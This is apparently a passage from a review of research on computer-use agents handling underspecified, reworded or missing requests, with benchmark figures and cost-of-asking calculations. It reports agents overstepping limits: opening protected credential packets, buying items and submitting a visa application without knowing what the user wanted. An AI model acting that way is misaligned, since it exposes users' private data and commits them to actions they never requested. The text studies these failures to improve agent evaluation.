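Breaking a rule is not necessarily bad behavior if nobody told the agent about the rule. The complete version of the meeting task forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that the packet contains protected credentials and is not needed. The version with missing limits removes both the ban and the warnings. It also tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful" and describes the packet as the complete validation packet for the task.

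An agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests. A conscientious new employee would probably do the same and be surprised to hear that it was a violation, so it is unfair to judge the agents by their 4.7% compliance rate. The rate also doesn't isolate the effect of a missing limit, because in tasks like this one the new wording encourages the forbidden step.

The figure is more useful as a measure of the user's risk. If someone forgets to mention a limit and the software labels a sensitive file as helpful, these agents will almost always open it. When the request stated the limits, the agents obeyed them in 98.7% of runs, so a sentence or two from the user would have prevented most of the breaches.

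The version with ambiguous limits is a somewhat fairer test of judgement. In the meeting task, the agent is still forbidden to retrieve clearly secret material, and is told to decide whether it needs the profile. A cautious agent could do the work without opening the profile or the packet. But both files are now described as helpful for the final submission, so an agent might learn that they are sensitive only after opening them. It would be fairer still to drop the ban from the request and keep the accurate descriptions, because an agent that then opened a file marked as private without needing it would have shown poor judgement.

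The 57-point drop in completion rate when the goal is missing reflects both bad guesses and appropriate questions. If a request only names a file, the only sensible response is to ask what the user wants. But nobody answered the agents' questions, and the grader still expected a line count, so an agent that always asked and then waited would have a completion rate of zero.

Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. For every run in which the agent asked something, they replaced the result with the same agent's average on the complete version. If *J* is the result of a run (1 for success, 0 for failure), *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and *F* is the agent's average with the complete request, the estimated result is

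(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

With this correction, success on requests without a goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. It would have reached 76.5%, the same as for complete requests, if the agents had asked every time. On requests with missing limits, success rises only to 3.2%, because the agents hardly ever asked. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that the user's answer supplies everything that was missing and ignores any limit the agent broke before asking.

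How often an agent asks questions also depends heavily on its harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of its incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw, but in only 3.0% of those in another called OpenClaw. If an agent never asks questions in one product, the same model may ask them in another.

### Agents that carry on without a task

An agent might fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is missing. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by replacing the task description with "xxxx" at 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs. The agent could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the available next steps. Its instructions explicitly allowed it to ask the user a question instead of acting.

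The runs came from three text-based simulations of household chores, science experiments and an online shop. Each model responded ten times to each situation.

| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
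| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

*Share of responses in which the model acted although it had no task*

In the science simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek asked about the task in more than half of their responses, while the Qwen models rarely asked. In the shop, every model almost always carried on, most likely because the next step seemed obvious. In the household simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when its earlier actions pointed to a particular next step, such as opening a cupboard it had just walked up to. It acted in 28.9% of responses when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

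Some of these actions were harmless, such as opening a cupboard, which is easy to undo and might be useful whatever the task is. The agent's earlier steps are also evidence about what the user wanted, since it presumably took them for a reason. Real users would rarely type "xxxx", so the percentages don't estimate how often agents ignore gaps in ordinary requests.

Buying something without knowing what the user wants is harder to excuse. After selecting grey on a page selling curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt did not state the user's goal, inferred from its own click that grey must have been a requirement, and bought the curtains. DeepSeek acted 960 times in the shop, and in 920 of those responses it stated that it lacked the user's requirements. An AI judge classified all 920 actions as ones whose correctness depended on the missing goal. Some agents in OSWorld 2.0 similarly submitted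 a visa application without asking for the missing evidence.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this. A model trained on recorded runs learns to predict the next recorded action, and it can often do so from the screen and the previous steps without using the task description. When they trained seven open models this way, the models' attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each part of its input, shifted from the task description towards the current situation.

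Attention weights alone are weak evidence, because later parts of the text can carry information about the task. So the researchers also replaced the task with one that made the recorded action wrong. In most settings, the models repeated that action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

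To counter this, they added a penalty during training. For each recorded response, they compared the prediction error when the model saw a different but similar task with the error when it saw the original task:

ρ = *L*(swapped task) / *L*(original task).

If the model uses the task description, the recorded response should be harder for it to predict when given the wrong task, so ρ should be high. The penalty applies whenever ρ falls below its value at the start of training. The penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%, and two other small models improved by similar or slightly smaller amounts.

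If the same thing happens in computer-use agents, training on complete, familiar tasks could raise benchmark scores while making agents less attentive to what a particular user asks for. But the training experiments used small models and text simulations, and nobody has repeated them with the leading agents on graphical interfaces.

### When a question is worth asking

Benchmarks can also encourage guessing. The original OSWorld has no simulated user, so an agent that stops to ask a question gets no answer and fails the task unless it carries on. Training an agent to score well on OSWorld therefore rewards guessing, even where a user would rather be asked.

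An agent that asked about everything would be no better. Suppose its best guess has a probability *q* of being right, a wrong guess costs the user *W* minutes, and a question costs *A* minutes. Guessing then costs (1 − *q*)*W* on average, and asking is worthwhile if

*A* < (1 − *q*)*W*.

In the slide task, the agent might be 80% sure where the user wants the copies. If moving misplaced copies takes the user one minute, guessing takes an average of 0.2 minutes of the user's time. Reading and answering a question would take half a minute, so the agent should guess.

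Suppose an agent is 95% sure which of two suppliers to pay, and a wrong payment takes two hours to sort out. Guessing wastes an average of 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes, while asking takes about one, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. If the user won't be back until morning, though, waiting for an answer could hold up the whole job overnight. The agent should then leave the payment as a draft and continue with the rest of the job. The draft might take the user two minutes to deal with the next day.

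The time spent answering questions adds up. A ten-minute task might have ten small details that the agent is 90% sure about, and each wrong guess might take three minutes to correct. If the agent guesses all ten, corrections would take three minutes on average. If it asks about each one separately and each question takes a minute, the questions would take as long as doing the task by hand. The agent could save time by asking about only the two or three most doubtful details, in one message at the start.

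The calculation works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. If it is 99.5% sure of the supplier but right only 90% of the time, it will pay without asking, which takes an average of 12 minutes instead of one. An agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions won't consider asking, which is probably why so few agents in AM-Bench asked about missing limits. For users with little time, Huang and colleagues recommend writing down the limits first, then the result they want, and then where to find the necessary files.

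## Whether rewording a request changes the result

Users rarely phrase a request the way a benchmark's builders would, even when they give the agent every detail it needs. The sixth premise was that the agent does the same job however the request is worded. This is hard to test because many changes in phrasing also change what the user is asking for, and because agents' results vary even when the wording stays the same.

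### What counts as a rewording

Two requests are rewordings of each other if anything that would satisfy one would also satisfy the other. They must match in the result they ask for, any limits on how the agent gets there, and whether the user wants the agent to act at all. For example, "Send Dana the March invoice by email" is a rewording of "Email Dana the March invoice."

| Change | New request | Same requirements? |
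|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Email Dana the March bill." | Yes, unless the folder also holds some other March bill |
| Polite question | "Could you email Dana the March invoice?" | Yes |
| Hint | "Dana still hasn't got the March invoice." | Unclear, because the user may want to know why |
| Omitted detail | "Email Dana the invoice." | No, because April's invoice would now fit too |
| Added condition | "Email Dana the March invoice, but show me the message first." | No, because sending it straight away is now wrong |

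Only the synonym and the polite question clearly keep the meaning of the request the same. If an agent responds to the hint by asking whether it should send the invoice, it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If it sends April's invoice after the user leaves out "March", it has mishandled an underspecified request, which the fifth premise covers. An agent that shows a draft when asked to has done what was asked, even if a grader written for the original request fails it.

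Researchers differ on what counts as a rewording. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested agents in a simulated house and counted hints as rewordings. "Put a book in sidetable" could become "the sidetable is currently missing a book" or "is the book in the sidetable yet?" Their agents could only act, so fetching the book was the only useful response, but an office assistant could reasonably answer the question with "no".

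Replacing a word with a synonym can also change what a request means. Kim and colleagues had three people check a sample of 328 rewordings and, after settling the disputed ones, concluded that 319 (97.3%) asked for the same thing as the original. The other nine all involved the names of objects, such as "saucepan" for "pot".

Another check of reworded instructions had much worse results. For *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues had one language model reword instructions for robots and another confirm that the meaning was unchanged. One of the researchers then read the 240 approved rewordings used in the tests and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. If no person checks machine-made rewordings, a test of rewording may partly measure how agents respond to different tasks.

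### Separating wording from chance

If an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task, two runs with identical wording will end differently 42% of the time:

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If a tester runs each wording once and the results differ on 42% of tasks, the wording may have had no effect, because repeated runs of the same wording can differ just as often. Only disagreement above the rate for identical runs counts as inconsistency.

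Agents differ in how often their results change when the same request is repeated, so testers have to measure this for each agent by repeating the original wording. Yang and colleagues ran six agents three times on each OSWorld task, and about 8% to 14% of each agent's pairs of runs on the same task gave different results. When one of the three results differs from the other two, two of the three possible pairs count as different.

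Let *p* be the agent's chance of success on a task with the original wording and *q* its chance with the new one. Two runs with different wordings then disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs with the same wording disagree, on average over the two wordings, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). The difference between these is

(*p* − *q*)².

If a rewording cuts the chance of success from 70% to 50%, it adds only 0.2², or four percentage points, to the rate of disagreement. Counting disagreements is therefore a poor way to detect even a serious effect. Running each wording several times and comparing the success rates is better.

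Evaluators should also compare results task by task, because averages can hide large effects. Suppose a rewording raises success from 50% to 80% on half the tasks and lowers it from 50% to 20% on the other half. The average stays at 50%, although success changed by 30 percentage points on every task. McNemar's test would miss this too, because it only detects a net change in the number of tasks solved.

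Rabanser and colleagues include rewording in their study of reliability, with examples such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Their measure of prompt robustness is

min(success rate with rewordings / success rate with original wording, 1).

An agent that completes 80% of tasks with the original wording and 72% with rewordings scores 0.9. The score is easy to understand, but because it is a ratio of averages, gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. The cap at 1 also biases the score slightly downward. Even if wording makes no difference, chance will push the success rate with rewordings below the original rate about as often as above it. The score falls in the first case but can't rise above 1 in the second, so on average it will be a little below 1.

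### Requests from 44 simulated users

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when different people ask for the same thing in their own words. It used 38 information tasks from Odysseys, such as comparing products on live websites, and 36 action tasks from REAL, such as booking a stay on a copy of a real site.

An AI model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 users, four for each of 11 subjects such as travel or food. The four were an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. Each user had a profile with 37 attributes, including income, patience and familiarity with technology. The model read the original instruction and wrote a request as that user would, without copying the instruction's sentences or structure. It could leave out anything the user wouldn't think to mention.

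The agent saw only this request and could ask the simulated user up to five questions. It worked in a Chrome browser but read the text of each page instead of screenshots. Each of nine models attempted every task once with the original instruction and once for each of four users, for 3,330 runs in total.

Graders scored every run against the original instruction. They scored information tasks by the share of requirements the agent met, and action tasks as pass or fail. Because the overall completion score includes partial credit, it is higher than the share of tasks the agents fully completed.

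| Who asked | Completion score | Fall from original | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | – | 4.04 |
| Experts | 0.504 | 27% | 3.59 |
| Practical users | 0.445 | 35% | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 0.414 | 40% | 3.42 |
| Older adults | 0.402 | 42% | 3.10 |

*Averages over nine models*

Across all the simulated users, completion fell 36%, from 0.689 to 0.441. It fell least for Grok 4.6 (28%) and most for MiniMax M3 (45%), with drops of 31% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Astra. The share of runs in which the agent met every requirement fell from 47.4% to between 22.5% and 27.4%, depending on the group.

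Chance can't explain a drop this large in all nine models. Scores also depended about as much on who made the request as on which model answered it. Each model's scores for its best and worst groups differed by 0.10 to 0.13, while the best and worst models differed by 0.14 on expert requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the second-highest score on the original instructions but the seventh-highest on requests from older adults.

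However, these users often changed the request as well as its wording. In one case, the original instruction named three businesses, but an older user asked only for a nearby gym. The agent, running on Kimi K3, found a different gym. The user was satisfied, but the grader marked every requirement as failed.

### Where the points went

Li, Cao and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs in which a model scored lower than it had on the original version of the task, and assigned a main cause to each drop.

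| Main cause | Share of lower-scoring runs |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on what the user had mentioned but got at least one requirement wrong | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements the user never mentioned | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped before the final step because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user had mentioned | 2.1% |

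Unmentioned requirements were the main cause of 22.9% of the older adults' losses but only 6.2% of the experts'. Experts more often asked for a draft or a chance to review the work, so the agent could do exactly what they wanted and still fail. Such requests accounted for 20.2% of their losses. This may be why experts had the lowest score of any group on professional tasks, 0.36, despite having the highest overall.

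Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to carry out what users have told them. The 59.9% is weaker support for this than it seems. Agents also get requirements wrong when given the original instruction, and a single run can't show whether the new request caused the error. An agent with a 70% chance of success under either wording will pass with the original and fail with the new one in 21% of pairs of runs, so some of the 1,230 runs would have scored lower even with the original request. The first category also includes runs where the agent missed both mentioned and unmentioned requirements.

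A rough calculation for GPT-6 Astra suggests a different explanation. On information tasks, it met 76.2% of requirements with the original instructions and 58.2% with the simulated users' requests. The users had mentioned about 76% of the requirements. If Astra had met those just as often as before and none of the others, its score would have been

0.762 × 0.757 ≈ 0.577,

which is almost exactly its actual score. If it also met one in five of the unmentioned requirements by luck, it must have met about 70% of the mentioned ones, six points fewer than with the original instructions. On these tasks, the new phrasing itself may have done little harm, and most of the drop could have come from what users left out. The calculation assumes that the omitted requirements were about as difficult as the rest, which may not be true.

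### Satisfaction, questions and user profiles

Meeting every requirement didn't always satisfy the simulated users. They gave the top rating to 62.7% of fully completed tasks, compared with 84.1% when the request was the original instruction. They rated 25.9% of them 3 or lower, compared with 9.5% for the original instruction.

Part of this gap may come from the raters. The same AI model rated the original instruction without a user profile, so it had no budget, deadline or reading habits to complain about. The ratings are also inconsistent. One simulated older user wanted to agree on a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. Two agents each stopped without sending the offer, and that user rated one 5 and the other 2. When two people rated a sample of runs, their ratings exactly matched the simulated user's only about 37% of the time, though they were usually within one point.

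Agents could ask about requirements the user had left out, but only 24% of their 609 questions did so. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

The researchers then tried two changes with GPT-6 Astra, using the same opening requests. In one, Astra could read the user's profile. Its score on information tasks fell by 0.027, and its score on action tasks rose by 0.028, which could be chance. Astra wrote longer answers for experts, who were more satisfied, and shorter ones for older adults, who were not. Its completion score on information tasks for older adults fell by 0.070 because the shorter answers met fewer requirements.

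In the other, Astra had to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the simulated users' requests barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks with the original instruction, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, partly because the simulated user invented new conditions when asked. In a travel task from the main experiment, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the replica site had data only for 2024, so every run failed. A person planning a real trip would know the date, so these results are weak evidence of how useful questions are to real users.

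The same AI model played every user and judged most of the results, so any bias in that model could affect the whole benchmark. Li, Cao and colleagues warn against applying the differences between groups to real populations. They also cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were wordier, more polite and more complete in their first requests. Real users might therefore leave out more, and agents might score even lower on the original checklist.

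### Changing only the words

Kim and colleagues were much stricter about keeping the task the same. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent does household chores. They made 6,554 rewordings of 29 kinds from 226 instructions. Some rephrased the action, as in "could you put a book in the sidetable?" Others changed the names of objects, as in "put a novel in the end table", and some did both.

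The tests covered small models trained in the simulation by reinforcement learning, and larger general models given only instructions on how to act. In the table, StraTA-7B is Qwen2.5-7B after this reinforcement learning.

| Model | Original wording | Only the action rephrased | Objects renamed with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 24.2% | 22.5% | 4.4% |
| StraTA-7B | 92.1% | 89.6% | 15.0% |
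| Qwen3-14B, general model | 82.1% | 77.5% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B, general model | 80.7% | 76.5% | 44.2% |

*Success rates; the last column includes requests that also rephrase the action*

Rephrasing the action lowered success only slightly on average. Most kinds of rephrasing, including polite requests, left success close to its original level, but literal questions and hints lowered it more. Adding a descriptive word while keeping the object's original name, as in "hardcover book", also had little effect. Replacing the name with a synonym lowered success drastically for the trained models and substantially for the general ones.

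A second test in a simulation of science experiments gave a similar result. Four trained agents had a mean score of 50.9 with the original instructions and between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the action was rephrased. Replacing the names of objects with synonyms cut the mean score to 29.9.

The small models could still interpret most synonyms, but they often failed to act on them during the task. When Kim and colleagues gave the trained 7B models a list of every object label in the household simulation, the models matched synonyms to the right labels almost 80% of the time. During the task, trained agents picked up the object in more than 90% of the steps at which it was in view when the request used the original name, but in only 20% to 56% when it used a synonym.

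An agent that has to find a "novel" and sees a "book" can't be sure the user means the book, because an unopened drawer may contain something labelled "novel". The same could happen on a computer if a user asks for something in the "bin" and the mail program has a "Deleted Items" folder, along with other folders the agent hasn't opened yet.

The researchers' remedy compares the user's word with the labels the agent has seen so far. It also estimates the chance *p* that one unexplored place will not reveal a better match. With *k* places left, the chance that the current best match will remain the best is

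*P* = *p*ᵏ.

If *p* is 0.9, *P* is about 35% with ten places left and 81% with two. As *P* rises, the program becomes more likely to replace the user's word with the label and pass the new instruction to the agent. Replacing words this way raised StraTA-7B's success with synonyms from 15.0% to 44.3% without further training, which supports the view that unfamiliar names caused many of the failures.

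The models in this study are far smaller than those behind the leading computer-use agents, and they worked with text instead of screens. The results show which kinds of rewording are worth testing, but not how much a synonym would lower the performance of an agent such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Short and detailed instructions on phones

A much larger change in wording made little difference to average success on phones. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues introduce GraceBench, 169 tasks in ten apps on physical Android phones. Each task has a concise instruction, which gives the goal and any necessary conditions, and a detailed one, which also lists steps that complete the task. Eleven models attempted every task once with each instruction.

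The agents succeeded in 655 of 1,859 runs with concise instructions (35.2%) and in 639 with detailed ones (34.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the eleven, completed 63.9% of tasks with either kind of instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse with concise instructions than with detailed ones (41.4% compared with 51.5%), while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B did better (23.7% compared with 16.6%).

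Although the averages were similar, the result changed in 442 pairs, or 23.8%. The agent succeeded only with the concise instruction in 229 of them and only with the detailed one in 213. The 23.8% is higher than the 8% to 14% variation between repeated runs of the OSWorld agents, but those were different agents doing different tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat any instruction unchanged, so their results don't show how much of the 23.8% was due to chance.

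The wording did affect how the agents worked. The share of steps that left the task's valid routes was 5.2 percentage points higher with concise instructions than with detailed ones. Among successful runs, 46.1% included such a detour with concise instructions, compared with 36.8% with detailed ones. A detour may only waste time, but in a real account it could also change a setting or open a private message.

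The detailed version tells the agent how to do the task, so these instructions are not strictly rewordings. But if full directions hardly change average success, adding a polite "could you" probably won't either.

### Practice with varied wording

Robots provide the clearest evidence that training can remove sensitivity to wording. The robot-control model OpenVLA had learned ten tasks with one instruction for each. Li, Tan and colleagues found that it succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with those instructions but only 47.6% when they were reworded. Further training with varied instructions eliminated this 38-point loss. A copy that received the same amount of further training with only the original instructions still lost 32 points when they were reworded.

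The robot also improved on phrasings that the researchers had kept out of training, so it probably hadn't just memorised more sentences. This suggests that developers of computer-use agents could get a similar improvement by varying the wording of their practice tasks, though results for robot arms may not apply directly to software.

Rewording the request several ways and choosing whichever of the resulting actions was closest to the others raised success only from 47.6% to 53.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. The rewordings all tended to lead the robot to make similar mistakes, so combining them couldn't restore the lost performance.

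Li, Tan and colleagues also gave robots the instruction for a different task in the same scene. On some sets of tasks, stronger models often completed the original task anyway, because they had learned to act on what they saw and hardly needed the instruction. Such a robot will seem consistent when someone rewords the request, but only because it isn't using the request. The agents that carried on after Liu and colleagues had replaced their task with "xxxx" would pass a rewording test for the same reason. A good test should therefore also include requests that differ in meaning, and check that the agent's behaviour changes.

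### Which changes do harm, and whether higher scores help

The effects in the table come from different benchmarks and scoring methods, so they give only a rough idea of which changes matter most.

| Change to the request | Kind of agent | Change in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rephrased | Small models trained in a science simulation | −0.5 to +1.3 points | Kim and colleagues |
| Action rephrased | Mistral-Small-3-24B, household simulation | −4.2 points | Kim and colleagues |
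| Concise instead of detailed instruction | Eleven models on phones | +0.9 points | Zhang and colleagues |
| Any rewording | Robot model trained with varied wording | +2.0 points | Li, Tan and colleagues |
| Objects renamed with synonyms | Small models trained in a science simulation | −21.0 points | Kim and colleagues |
| Objects renamed with synonyms | Mistral-Small-3-24B, household simulation | −36.5 points | Kim and colleagues |
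| Any rewording | Robot model trained with one wording per task | −38.0 points | Li, Tan and colleagues |
| User's own request, with details added or left out | Nine current general models in a browser | −24.8 points | Li, Cao and colleagues |

Rabanser and colleagues give some further reason to think that wording is not agents' worst problem. They say research is most needed on consistency between identical runs and on agents' ability to predict their own failures, rather than on robustness. But their robustness score also covers tool failures and changes in the environment, so this is only indirect evidence about wording.

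None of these studies shows that agents with higher benchmark scores are generally more consistent when a request is reworded. In *PersonaCUABench*, models with higher scores on the original instructions did not lose a smaller share of their score when simulated users made the requests (the correlation was only −0.14). With nine models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, and the simulated users changed more than the wording.

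The results for general models in the household simulation are more encouraging, because the stronger models lost a smaller share of their success when instructions were reworded. The two models that completed more than 80% of tasks with the original wording lost 21% and 27% of their success across all the rewordings, while the two that completed less than 55% lost 43% and 46%. Kim and colleagues caution that weaker models are also unstable on the original instructions, so the effect of wording is hard to isolate. Stronger robot models also lost a smaller share of the success that depended on the instruction.

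When models are trained for a particular benchmark, the one that scores higher on it may not do better on reworded instructions. In the household simulation, one trained 7B model beat another by about ten points on the original instructions (86.0% to 75.8%) but was slightly behind on the rewordings (49.8% to 50.9%).

The simulation also provides a direct estimate of how much of the gain from training carries over to reworded requests, because the same model attempted the same tasks before and after training. With the original wording, training raised the success rate from 24.2% to 92.1%, a gain of 67.9 points. When requests rephrased only the action, the success rate rose from 22.5% to 89.6%, so about 99% of the gain carried over. When requests used new names for objects, it rose from 4.4% to 15.0%, so only about 16% of the gain carried over.
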